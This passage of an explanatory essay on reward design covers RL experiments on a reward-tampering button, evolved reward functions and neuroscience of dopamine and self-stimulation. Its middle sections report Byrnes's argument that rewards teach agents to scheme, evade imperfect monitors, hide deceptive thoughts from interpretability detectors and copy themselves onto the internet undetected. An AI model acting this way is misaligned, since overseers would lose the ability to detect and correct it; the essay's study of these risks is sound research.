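In some runs, Metoyer turned an otherwise useless action into a button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it is reward tampering, because it changes the reward function's input without the agent having explored or opened anything. The agent was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each row of the table covers 20 pairs of runs in DoorKey, or 20 runs of each kind in KeyCorridor. "Rescaled" means the algorithm adjusted the size of its learning signal within each batch of experience.

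| Puzzle | Growth of needs per step | Learning signal | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Rescaled | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Not rescaled | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Rescaled | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Not rescaled | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Rescaled | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

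In DoorKey, the agents solved the puzzle in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it. Agents with no needs, which received only a rescaled reward for solving the puzzle, succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, a higher rate than the agents with needs achieved when the button was present.

Pressing the button did not earn the agent more reward than solving the puzzle, whereas Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent did earn more by using the delusion box. The sum of drive reductions given earlier can never exceed D₀, because a drive can't be negative. An agent that never solves the puzzle can therefore earn at most 0.75, however often it presses. After the first press, each press only recovers the reward lost as the needs grew since the previous one. If the agent presses every seventh step at the slower growth rate and does nothing else, each need climbs to 6/160 between presses.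 The agent loses about 0.004 in total during that climb, and the next press restores it.

Metoyer then calculated how much an agent could earn by solving each puzzle, using 200 layouts of each. An agent could earn at least 1.46 on every layout by pressing the button at the start, going to the goal and sometimes pressing the button again just before reaching it. The best plan therefore includes tampering once or twice, but it also solves the puzzle. The trained DoorKey agents earned only about 0.7, so they had failed to learn the plan that earned the most reward.

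The agents looked more aimless than addicted. They chose among the seven actions almost at random, picking up the key in most episodes but rarely opening the door. At the slower growth rate, they pressed the button less often than a purely random agent would. Metoyer calls the result wireheading, but also says, more carefully, that the algorithm failed to learn the task and its behaviour stayed diffuse.

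The proposed explanation is that random behaviour was already good enough. An agent that picks actions at random presses the button about 91 times in 640 steps, which keeps its needs close to zero and earns nearly all of the 0.75. The button gives reward immediately, while a random agent rarely reaches the goal, so the goal has little influence on learning. The logs fit this explanation. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with a button reached the goal at least once, half of them within about 27,000 of the 2 million training steps, but few learned to reach it reliably. Metoyer didn't test the explanation directly.

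Penalizing button presses solved the problem. In DoorKey, with slowly growing needs and a rescaled signal, the agents succeeded in 1 of 20 runs with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01 per press, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1 or 1. Metoyer had predicted only 3 successes at 0.1. This is encouraging, but a designer can penalize tampering only if they know which actions count as tampering. The grid had one such action, and it was labeled. A designer who could identify every reset in a real machine might be able to block them outright instead of penalizing them.

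Some agents without a button found another exploit. They picked up the key, dropped it and picked it up again, relieving the same need each time. Nearly all the DoorKey agents whose needs grew fastest did this, although it made them worse off because their other two needs stayed almost completely unmet. Some KeyCorridor agents also did this early in training, but by the end all but one of the 80 had largely stopped, and that one still solved the puzzle.

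The experiment used two simple puzzles and one learning algorithm, with nearly the same settings. One setting controls how strongly the algorithm encourages random behaviour, and a different value might have prevented the agents' failures. The calculation of the best plan came after the experiments and assumes a view of the whole grid, whereas the agents saw only a seven-by-seven patch. Metoyer registered predictions in advance and reported that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed. Even so, the difference between 71 successes and 2 is too large to be due to chance, so a learner can still abandon a task after a cap removes the reason to do so.

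### Not lying and not getting caught

All these drives concern the agent's own needs. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), some agents could also observe a partner's internal state. But if an agent's reward depends only on its own hunger, knowing that a partner is hungry doesn't make feeding the partner rewarding. Something has to turn a belief about another agent into a reward. Steven Byrnes thinks that the human brain does this, and that designers of powerful AI will have to learn how.

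In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that a "behaviorist" reward, which takes no account of the agent's thoughts, can't distinguish "do not lie" from "do not get caught lying". Suppose the cleaning robot can save effort worth 1 by sweeping dirt under a rug, and its owner penalizes it by 5 whenever she sees this. Hiding dirt is then worth −4 when she is watching and +1 when she isn't. She wants the robot to learn never to hide dirt, but "never hide dirt while she is watching" predicts its rewards better.

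Byrnes expects this to get worse as agents become more capable. Each small deception that goes unpunished teaches the agent that undetected rule-breaking is good. Eventually it becomes the kind of agent he warned Silver and Sutton about, and might copy itself onto the internet once it can do so undetected. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive, since learning algorithms often fail to find strategies that would increase their reward.

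Several objections propose better policing. Developers could set traps that give an agent an apparent chance to escape and penalise it for trying. Byrnes compares such an agent to a prisoner who has been punished for a few escape attempts. If a riot leaves the gates open and the guards dead, the prisoner will still walk out, because punishment taught him which attempts fail but didn't make him want to stay. Developers could also use AI assistants to watch for bad behaviour. Byrnes grants that this might keep an agent from getting very far, but any imperfect monitor still rewards the agent for avoiding detection.

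Another objection is that a learner should prefer "follow the rules" to "follow the rules unless nobody will notice" because it is simpler. Byrnes points out that game-playing programs easily learn that touching the ghosts in *Pac-Man* is bad except when they turn blue. A preference for simple rules matters only when the evidence leaves the question open, and here the agent has already found that breaking the rules unnoticed brings reward.

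A further objection is that companies already train language models on human ratings without producing agents that want to launch coups. Byrnes's point about imitation, which he made against Silver and Sutton, is one answer. He also answered in 2025 that training on ratings was too weak to create strong new goals. His argument therefore applies mainly to agents whose abilities come from reinforcement learning, and he expected the behavior of language models to become less reassuring as companies relied more on reinforcement learning.

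The word "behaviorist" also covers rewards over world features, but the argument applies only to reward functions that have to rely on cameras and human observers. At present, that includes every function anyone can build. A function with perfect access to the floor would count the dirt under the rug, so the agent would gain nothing by hiding it there.

### A spider you can't see

Byrnes instead proposes a reward that depends partly on what the agent believes. In *Reward Function Design*, he uses spiders as an example. Seeing a large spider is unpleasant, and evolution could produce this reaction fairly directly with a circuit that responds to small, skittering shapes. Knowing that there is a spider behind you is also unpleasant, but no simple circuit can detect that knowledge.

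An ordinary reinforcement learner would at first expect something bad from a hidden spider, because the thought of the spider would resemble the sight of it. But it would receive no penalty while its eyes were shut, so it would gradually learn that unseen spiders are fine. A robot makes the same mistake when it covers its camera lens and concludes that the floor is clean.

Byrnes proposes that the brain avoids the mistake with a second learner, which sits before the reward instead of after it. He describes it in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. It works roughly as follows:

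1. An innate detector in the brainstem notices a skittering shape and sets off a reaction such as a jolt of alarm.
2. The same detector pulls attention to the spider, so that the person is thinking about it and not about something else.
3. A predictor learns which thoughts go with the alarm. It learns only while the person is attending to what they see.
4. Later, somebody says that there is a spider behind the chair. The predictor recognises the thought and sets off the alarm itself, producing a real negative reward.

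The third step matters most. The predictor stops learning when the person is only imagining things, so closing one's eyes doesn't teach it that spiders are harmless.

A robot built this way might find it unpleasant to know about dirt under a cloth. The belief-based reward that Everitt and colleagues discuss uses a function that, if written for one way of storing beliefs, could misread another, whereas a predictor that keeps learning can keep up as the agent's concepts change. But the predictor must stop learning whenever the camera is unreliable. If it kept updating while the cloth was over the lens, it would learn to associate thoughts of hidden dirt with clean readings. The designer would still have to specify when the camera is trustworthy, as the theory of reward as evidence also required.

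### Sympathy, approval and aliens

Byrnes thinks a similar mechanism explains why people care about each other. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and touch, and a predictor extends this response to people one is only thinking about. When this system signals the presence of another person, it briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily sensations. Any feeling that arises then is likely to be a simulation of what the other person feels, and the brain can treat it as one. If the other person is a friend, their pleasure is rewarding and their pain is punishing.

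The same circuit could make people want others to like them. When a friend looks you in the eye and smiles, the friend is feeling pleasure and is also thinking about you. Byrnes calls the result "Approval Reward". People can get a weaker form of this reward by imagining how they look to someone they admire, and he suggests that this is what pride is. For example, a person who wears baggy jeans because their friends like the style can feel proud even when alone.

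This is Byrnes's answer to the problem of getting caught. In one of his thought experiments, an all-powerful being offers to buy your spouse a bubble tea if you press a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens. The aliens are too far away ever to affect you, and nobody will know. Most people would refuse. Byrnes says this is because the thought of the aliens suffering is itself unpleasant to the person pressing the button. An agent whose reward depends only on visible events would lose no reward by pressing it.

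People learn from rewards throughout their lives without all becoming schemers, but Byrnes's explanation for this is a conjecture about the brain. He is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors. He describes the specific circuits for sympathy and approval as much more speculative and "oversimplified at best", and can only guess where some of their parts are. Upbringing or fear of punishment might also explain why people don't all become schemers, although fear of punishment doesn't easily explain the aliens.

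The human example is also mixed. In Byrnes's account, the same circuit makes a friend's pain unpleasant and an enemy's pain enjoyable, and the wish to be liked leads to status-seeking. He warns that an AI with similar drives might feel compassion for other AIs and none for people. A reward can also depend on the agent's thoughts and still be unsafe. Byrnes thinks curiosity, which is a reward of this type, makes an agent harder to align.

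### Can the reading survive the training?

A designer who wanted to copy this in a machine would need a tool that reads the machine's thoughts and feeds the result into its reward. Many safety researchers consider training on the output of such a tool one of the worst ways to use it. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes the objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." If training penalises every thought that a deception detector picks up, the model may stop deceiving, or it may start deceiving in a form that the detector misses. If it does the latter, it has learned to avoid getting caught for its thoughts, as an agent can for its actions, and the developers have also lost their means of finding out.

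Byrnes agrees with this for language models, where the same training process changes everything in the network. He thinks brains avoid the most direct form of the problem because they update beliefs and desires separately, changing beliefs when predictions fail and desires when rewards arrive. A penalty for deceptive thoughts can make them less attractive, but it can't directly rewrite the beliefs that the detector reads.

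In February 2026, Byrnes added that this reply was too simple. Suppose the agent already has two deceptive plans, one that sets off the detector and one that happens not to. The penalty didn't create the second plan, but the agent will learn to prefer it. The agent may also reach an undetected plan gradually, through plans that set off the detector a little less each time. Byrnes still considers the approach worth studying, but accepts that it might not work at all.

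People seem to do something similar. Someone who finds a beggar's distress painful can give the beggar money, or cross the road and think about something else. Crossing the road is equivalent to covering the lens, and it relieves the pain without changing the person's beliefs about the beggar. Byrnes concedes that human social instincts are less reliably kind in practice than they appear in theory.

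Researchers also disagree about whether anyone should work on this. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends the research while acknowledging the fear that AI companies would adopt the technique and ruin their own methods for checking whether a model is scheming. That would happen only if the technique were useful enough to adopt. Byrnes's defence relies on a separation between beliefs and desires that is part of his model of the brain but is absent from current language models.

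## What animal reward systems measure

Many of the proposals so far draw on animal biology. Keramati and Gutkin start from bodily needs, de Font-Reaulx from innate learning signals, and Byrnes from circuits in the brainstem. How strongly biology supports these proposals depends on which facts an animal's reward signal tracks.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that psychologists use "reward" for objects or events, such as food, that an animal will come back for. The reward in a learning algorithm corresponds instead to a signal that neurons produce. This signal always arises inside the animal, even when an apple triggers it, so we can't tell from its location whether it tracks the apple, the animal's hunger or both.

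### Dopamine and the prediction error

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys with the temporal-difference error, δ. The neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received juice it didn't expect. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, they fired at the light instead of the juice. If the juice then didn't come, their firing dropped. These three responses match the three errors in the earlier example of the mouse and the cheese. *The Evaluative Mind* (Haas, 2023) recounts how the discovery led researchers to apply reinforcement learning to vision, attention, memory and decision-making.

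But the discovery concerns how brains learn from reward, and it provides little evidence about what the reward is. The r in the formula for δ could stand for the sweetness of the juice, the sugar in it or the relief of thirst. The dopamine burst would move from the juice to the light in each case, so the finding is compatible with all four ways of defining reward.

Later work has also complicated the match between dopamine and δ, and suggests that dopamine may carry more than a single score. Dopamine often rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it can predict, although a fully predicted reward should produce no error. Petrova (2026), in *A new dual-process theory solves the mystery of dopamine ramps*, reports on a model that explains the rise by combining two kinds of learning. Experiments in rats and people suggest that dopamine also helps them learn features of a reward that don't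 affect its value. The preprint *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* says the standard theory doesn't easily explain how animals learn about several rewards at once, or why dopamine responses differ across the striatum, a region involved in learning and choice. It proposes that dopamine serves a broader objective, which includes a penalty for departing from default behavior.

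### From the mouth to the blood

Food and water give better clues about what goes into the reward, r. A meal takes time to nourish an animal, and an animal that waited for that nourishment before learning would struggle to tell which mouthful was responsible. Taste gives an early estimate of a food's value, since sweet things usually contain sugar. Sensors in the gut then respond to what has arrived, and changes in the blood follow.

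In 2008, Ivan de Araujo and colleagues tested whether the signals that follow swallowing are rewarding without taste, using mice that lacked a protein needed to taste sweetness. At first these mice drank about as much plain water as sugar water. After several sessions with each drink, they came to prefer the place where they had drunk sugar water. Sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories, didn't have this effect. Sugar also triggered dopamine release in their striatum.

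The brain corrects its estimate of thirst in a similar way. In studies published in 2016 and 2019, Christopher Zimmerman and colleagues recorded from neurons that make mice thirsty. The activity of these neurons fell soon after a thirsty mouse began to drink, well before the water could have changed its blood. If the mouse drank very salty water, the activity fell at first and then rose again as signals arrived from the gut. Water delivered straight into the stomach also reduced the neurons' activity. The neurons combined information from the mouth, the gut and the blood.

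This supports a reward that depends on internal state, but that state is partly a forecast. If relief from thirst is rewarding, the reward begins with the first gulps, before the body starts to rehydrate. The mouth's signal can be wrong, as it is for salt water, and the gut's signal then corrects it. This resembles de Font-Reaulx's view of reward as evidence but doesn't prove it, because the mice would behave the same way if each sensor added its own amount to a fixed reward, with no estimate of a latent value.

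An animal's sensors fail in different ways, which is useful to a designer. A cleaning robot could likewise check its camera against the weight of the dirt in its bin. A cloth over the camera would hide dirt on the floor but add no weight to the bin, although a robot that could reach the scales might learn to press on them.

But bodily needs can't fully explain what animals find rewarding. Matan Cohen and Shir Atzil have proposed that people do things because of an "immediate metabolic gain" and not simply because they feel good, according to AlphaGalileo's *Brain’s Reward System May Be About Energy, Not Pleasure, Study Finds*. This is hard to reconcile with older experiments that Singh and colleagues describe. Hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window.

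Animals seem to have evolved to find novelty rewarding in itself, rather than merely learning that exploring leads to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn this. Exploration also keeps its appeal when no food follows, whereas a stimulus that is rewarding only because it predicts food loses its appeal. Whether a place is new depends on the place and on what the animal remembers, so a reward for novelty needs both a world feature and an internal state.

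### Salt that was never good before

In the taste experiments, the animals could learn from what they drank. In a 2014 experiment described in the essay *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge tested what happens when an animal's needs change and it has no chance to learn.

The rats had never been short of salt. In a test cage, a small stick came out of the wall and a sound played for eight seconds, then a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats hated the spray and soon treated the stick as a bad sign. One pressed itself against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected the rats with chemicals that made them feel severely short of salt. The next time the stick appeared, with no spray, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it.

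A learner that stores only one value for the stick can't do this. Suppose each spray gave a reward of −1, so the stick's value had fallen to about −1. The injection changes the reward salt would give, but the stored value stays at −1 until the rat tastes salt in its new condition. The rats approached the stick before they had tasted it. Their brains must have combined a prediction of salt with an innate rule that salt is good when the body lacks it.

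Other rats failed at a seemingly easier version of the problem. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats when they were thirsty instead of hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had earlier drunk sugar water while thirsty.

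Timing may explain the difference. The salt came immediately after the stick, whereas a rat that pressed the lever still had to walk to the drink and open a flap. In a related experiment, rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when full, but rarely opened the flap to get the food. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* explains this with the two-part model from Byrnes's account of spiders. Innate circuits track what the body needs but receive only crude predictions, such as "salt is coming", which fade quickly when there are steps in between. For anything further off, the rat relies on values it learned in the past. This is a plausible explanation of both results, though other differences between the experiments might matter too.

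These results bear on the disagreement between Demski and Byrnes about whether an agent can consult its reward function while planning. The salt-deprived rats seem to have done something close to that for an outcome seconds away, while the rats at the lever used an out-of-date value. An artificial agent could also use out-of-date values. If a designer makes its reward depend on an internal state such as battery level, its value function must also account for that state, or the agent will keep pursuing things it no longer needs.

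### Why evolution doesn't just reward fitness

So far we have sugar, water, salt and novelty, but natural selection favours none of these as such. It favours leaving descendants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, explain the gap by separating two functions. A fitness function F scores an agent's whole life, and a reward function r guides its learning during that life. The optimal reward function is the one whose learners achieve the highest fitness on average:

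$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\left[F(h)\right]$$

E is an environment sampled from those the agent might face, and h is the agent's lifetime history in E as it learns from r. One of the candidate rewards is fitness itself, so the optimal reward does at least as well as rewarding fitness directly. It may do better because real learners have short lives and limited senses.

Singh and colleagues tested this on a grid of 36 squares that barriers divided into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating satisfied the agent's hunger for one step and added 1 to its fitness. Drinking didn't add to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After drinking, the agent had a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. The food and water stayed in place for a lifetime of 75,000 steps, but their corners varied between lifetimes, so each agent had to find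 them for itself.

A reward function in this world assigned a number to each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers tried 3,240 of them, and this one did best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. It penalises thirst by 0.04, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst when the agent was hungry. But the penalty had to be about the right size, because agents penalised too heavily for thirst didn't eat often enough.

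The gap can be far larger. In a later experiment, Singh and colleagues put an agent in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. There was a worm at the end of one corridor, and when the agent ate it, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could see a worm only when standing on it, and its learning method wrongly treated the current observation as containing all the relevant information. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

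| What the agent was rewarded for | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus actions it hadn't taken recently | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because it kept expecting worms where it had found them before. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to trying actions the agent had not tried recently. The second reward, which depends on the agent's own history, made it search the corridors systematically.

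This is a problem for the view that designers should reward the feature of the world they care about. A designer who wanted the agent to eat worms and rewarded only that would have done much worse than one who rewarded nothing. OpenAI's researchers had a milder version of this problem when they trained their Dota program only on wins and losses.

However, the best reward depends on the learner's limitations. An agent that could see the worms would waste time if it still received most of its reward for variety. The search also needed a fitness function, for which the researchers counted worms. A designer who can't define a good outcome can't use this method to find a reward for it. The agents also couldn't tamper with anything, so the experiments don't test whether the best rewards remain good when tampering is possible.

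The framework also affects how we should read the claim that reward is evidence. Carruthers argues in *On Valence* that the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience represents its adaptive value. If so, even the best available representation can be systematically biased. In the worm experiment, for example, the best reward hugely overstated the importance of variety. De Font-Reaulx's simple learner needs a signal that is right on average, and we have no particular reason to expect evolution to produce one.

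### Rewards that evolve without a score

In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) simulated animals that moved around a flat world and ate food to gain energy. The animals lost a little energy at every step, and more when they moved hard. An animal with less energy was more likely to die and less likely to have a child. The researchers did not use a fitness function to choose which animals reproduced.

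Each animal learned from the reward

$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\,n_t + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,|a_t|$$

where n_t is the number of pieces of food it ate at that step and |a_t| is how hard it moved. A child inherited its parent's two weights with small random changes, but had to learn how to behave from scratch. The weights began near 0 and could range from −10 to 10.

After 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was positive in nearly all the animals, and usually above 4. The movement weight was less predictable. In three of five runs it became slightly negative, which saves energy as fatigue does. In the other two it became strongly positive, so the animals were rewarded for exertion itself. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that this reward helps the young, who would otherwise receive none until they happened to find food, but it wastes energy in adults who already know how to forage.

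The weights also depended on the environment. In a smaller world with denser food, the animals ate more than four times as much per step, and the food weight stayed small because almost any animal could survive. When the food kept moving from corner to corner, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs.

The same world therefore produced animals that liked exertion and animals that disliked it, so we should be cautious about copying a particular human or animal drive just because evolution has tested it. The drive may be one of several that worked, and it may have worked only in the conditions of the time. But the simulation allowed only two inputs to the reward, so we can't infer from it which inputs evolution would have selected from a longer list.

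### Does the brain use one scale?

In that simulation, the formula added food and exertion together, so the animals had a single scale by design. Real animals also have to weigh food against safety, rest and company. Many neuroscientists think animals do this with a "common currency", a single scale on which the brain can measure how much better any option is than another. Vamplew and colleagues disagree, and cite biology in their case against a single reward.

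*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) argues that the brain values different goods on a single scale. Activity in parts of the striatum and the prefrontal cortex rises with the value of what someone is offered, whether that is food, money, an attractive face or a moral outcome, and it predicts what people choose. A single scale also leaves the brain less to store and update. To compare 100 kinds of goods directly, a brain would need 4,950 exchange rates, one for each pair, and would have to revise 99 of them whenever the value of one good changed. With a single scale, it would need 100 values and would revise only one.

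Haas makes the broader claim that assigning value helps the mind select what to perceive, attend to and remember, as well as what to do. For example, when each eye sees a different picture, people see the two alternate, and a picture associated with reward tends to dominate. This is good evidence that reward influences much more than deliberate choice, but it doesn't show that all these processes share one scale of value, since each could have its own.

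Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally computes economic values. Many researchers have looked for these values in the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes. In one well-known study, neurons there responded weakly to option B when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. The neurons therefore seem to encode which option the animal prefers rather than how much B is worth. If they did encode worth, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should together produce the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tested this.

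They also point out that people often choose by shortcuts. One is to compare options on the most important dimension and move on to the next only if the difference is small. For example, you might compare flats by rent first and ignore differences under £50.

| Flat | Rent | Quietness |
|---|---|---|
| A | £900 | Low |
| B | £940 | Medium |
| C | £980 | High |

Suppose you prefer flat B to flat A and flat C to flat B, because the rents are close and you want quiet. But you prefer A to C, because A is £80 cheaper. These choices violate transitivity, which Bowling and colleagues' theorem requires, so no set of values for the three flats can produce them. Sripada replies that people learn which shortcut to use by tracking how well each one works, so value enters earlier, when they choose the shortcut. There is experimental support for this, but Sripada thereby concedes that the person doesn't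 compare the flats themselves on a single scale.

Hayden and Niv's other argument comes from reinforcement learning. Some algorithms adjust the policy directly and never store the value of an action. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, an agent trained this way may end up with preferences of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always chooses an action that yields the most juice, but nobody could work out from its preferences how much juice any action yields.

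Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, answer that these algorithms still need value in order to learn. A typical one changes the policy's settings, θ, in the direction

$$\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The gradient points towards settings that make the action a_t more likely in state s_t, and G_t, the return that followed, is an estimate of that action's value. The agent strengthens each action in proportion to this estimate and then discards it. Fox and Loewenstein suggest that researchers overlook this because so many experiments use one-step choices, in which an action's value is just its immediate reward.

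A common scale during learning could still explain an experiment that seems to refute a common currency, though the experiment counts against the idea that people look up a stored value when they choose. People learned which of two options brought gains more often, and which of two others brought losses less often. When they later had to choose across the pairs, they tended to prefer the option with fewer losses to the one with fewer gains, although only the second could earn them anything. Suppose these two options were worth −0.25 and +0.25 on average, in pairs whose averages were −0.5 and +0.5. A learner that compares each outcome with the average for its pair gets an average error of +0.25 for the first option and −0.25 for the second. It will come to prefer the first, even though every number in the calculation is on one scale.

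Sripada goes further and treats the success of such algorithms as evidence that brains have a common currency. Fox and Loewenstein, more carefully, argue that the algorithms need value because they maximise an expected sum of discounted rewards, which animals may not do. Animals may dislike risk, for instance, or discount the future differently. Fox and Loewenstein would rather test those assumptions than argue about which algorithm the brain uses.

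Their caution seems right, and it limits what a designer can conclude from the dispute. A common scale would show that one number is enough to train an animal with many needs, but not that the animal wants the number. A learner can use a return to adjust its policy without representing that return as a goal.

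## Whether people and animals pursue pleasure or its causes

Stimulating the brain through an electrode tests more directly whether an animal wants the signal, because the animal can work for stimulation that brings no food, water or anything else it needs. The psychologist James Olds discovered by accident that a rat would seek such stimulation, while giving it quarter-second shocks as it wandered around an open field. The National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999) reports that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock. An X-ray suggested that the electrode was in or near the septal area, towards the front of the brain, though according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* nobody verified this definitively.

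In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats press a lever to deliver electric current to their brains. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, they scored each 30-second interval by whether the rat had pressed at least once. If a rat pressed more when the lever delivered current than when it didn't, they inferred that the electrode was in a rewarding area.

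*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) showed how hard rats would work for electrical stimulation of the brain. Without current, they stepped on a pedal about 25 times in the first hour and at most five times in each later hour. With current through a well-placed electrode, they stepped on it hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and up to 7,000. One rat kept up more than 2,000 an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. To get more stimulation, well-fed rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet, and they put up with far more pain than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would for a meal.

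Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed their pressing considerably when they had access to the pedal all day. The rats also learned a maze to reach the pedal, so they weren't just pressing compulsively. Their first run of the day, before any stimulation that day, took over 100 seconds on day one and 12 seconds on day four.

Olds thought the results gave some support to hedonism, the view that animals pursue pleasure. The results fit another explanation equally well. If the current acts on the brain's learning system as a large reward does, the temporal-difference update will raise the value of the pedal, and then of the corridors that lead to it. The rat will then run the maze even if it doesn't enjoy the current and has no idea of a signal to pursue.

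People can say what they feel. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* describes how the psychiatrist Robert Heath began implanting electrodes in the 1950s in patients institutionalised with conditions such as epilepsy and schizophrenia. One patient, known as B-19, stimulated himself about 1,500 times in three hours. A report by Moan and Heath, quoted on the web page *Robert Heath*, describes "an almost overwhelming euphoria" and says that he protested when the researchers disconnected him. The researchers were trying to change his sexual orientation, so they were not neutral observers.

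*Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, which describes two patients, concludes that people will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure, so a high rate isn't enough to show that someone is enjoying it. Electrodes can produce pleasant feelings, though. The British Psychological Society reported on a woman with epilepsy whose seizures began with a feeling of bliss. She had the same feeling when neurologists stimulated part of her insula, a region that helps represent the state of the body.

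### Wanting without liking

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews three decades of evidence that the brain separates "wanting", the pull that a reward or a cue for it exerts on behaviour, from "liking", the pleasure of getting the reward. Researchers measure liking in rats by watching their faces, since rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

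Dopamine seems to drive the pursuit of rewards but not the pleasure they give. When researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. They still licked their lips normally when sugar water reached their mouths, which suggests they still enjoyed it. Increasing dopamine made rats work harder for food but didn't make them like it more. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine, doesn't increase people's ratings of pleasure either.

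People can even want something without consciously wishing for it. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, but they still pressed the cocaine button more often.

This weakens the case for reading self-stimulation as the pursuit of pleasure, because the electrode may have increased only wanting. In 1991 Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested this with electrodes in the hypothalamus, one of the main areas where Olds had found self-stimulation. The current made rats eat at least four times as much as usual, but they didn't lick their lips more at sweet tastes and, if anything, showed more disgust. The stimulation might still have felt pleasant, which a rat's reaction to sugar wouldn't reveal, but the pressing alone doesn't show that it did.

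If dopamine carries the prediction error, the pressing might also persist because the electrode produces that error directly. Unlike the error from an ordinary reward, this error would not shrink as the animal learned to predict the stimulation, so the pedal's value would keep rising with each press.

### Pleasure as a loan

If wanting drives behaviour, it isn't obvious why animals need liking. Dayan proposes in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* that liking helps them learn sooner. On this view, liking is an early estimate of a food's value, based on its taste, which signals from the gut later confirm or cancel.

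Dayan models this with potential-based shaping, a technique that Andrew Ng and colleagues developed for artificial agents. Let φ(s) be a quick guess at how good state s is. The learner adds the change in φ to its prediction error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + [\varphi(s_{t+1}) - \varphi(s_t)] + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The term in square brackets is a bonus for moving to a state that looks better. Over a whole episode from s₀ to s_T, everything in between cancels:

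$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} [\varphi(s_{t+1}) - \varphi(s_t)] = \varphi(s_T) - \varphi(s_0)$$

Dayan sets φ to 0 at the end, so the bonuses add up to −φ(s₀). The agent can't change its starting state, so every policy receives the same total bonus. If two policies earn 5 and 3 without shaping and φ(s₀) is 2, they earn 3 and 1 with shaping, and the better policy remains better. With discounting, the bonus becomes γφ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t), and the terms cancel the same way.

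If a designer gives an agent a bonus for approaching a goal but no penalty for moving away, the agent can accumulate reward by going in circles. Potential-based shaping prevents this by making the penalty for moving away exactly equal to the bonus for approaching.

Dayan simulated three flavours to show what this would mean for eating.

| Flavour | Sweetness (φ) | Nutrition (r) | What happens to its learned value |
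|---|---|---|---|
| Not sweet, very nutritious | 0 | 2 | Rises slowly, but ends highest |
| Very sweet, no nutrition | 2 | 0 | Rises very quickly, then falls to 0 |
| Moderately sweet and nutritious | 1 | 1 | Rises quickly and stays there |

The very sweet flavour earns a bonus of 2 when the animal tastes it and loses 2 when no nourishment follows. Dayan compares liking to a loan that wanting has to repay. On this account, pleasure can't be what the animal is ultimately trying to maximise, because the bonus for a pleasant taste is cancelled if no nourishment follows. A current that added a bonus at every press and never subtracted it later would break this rule, and the animal would have no reason to stop pressing.

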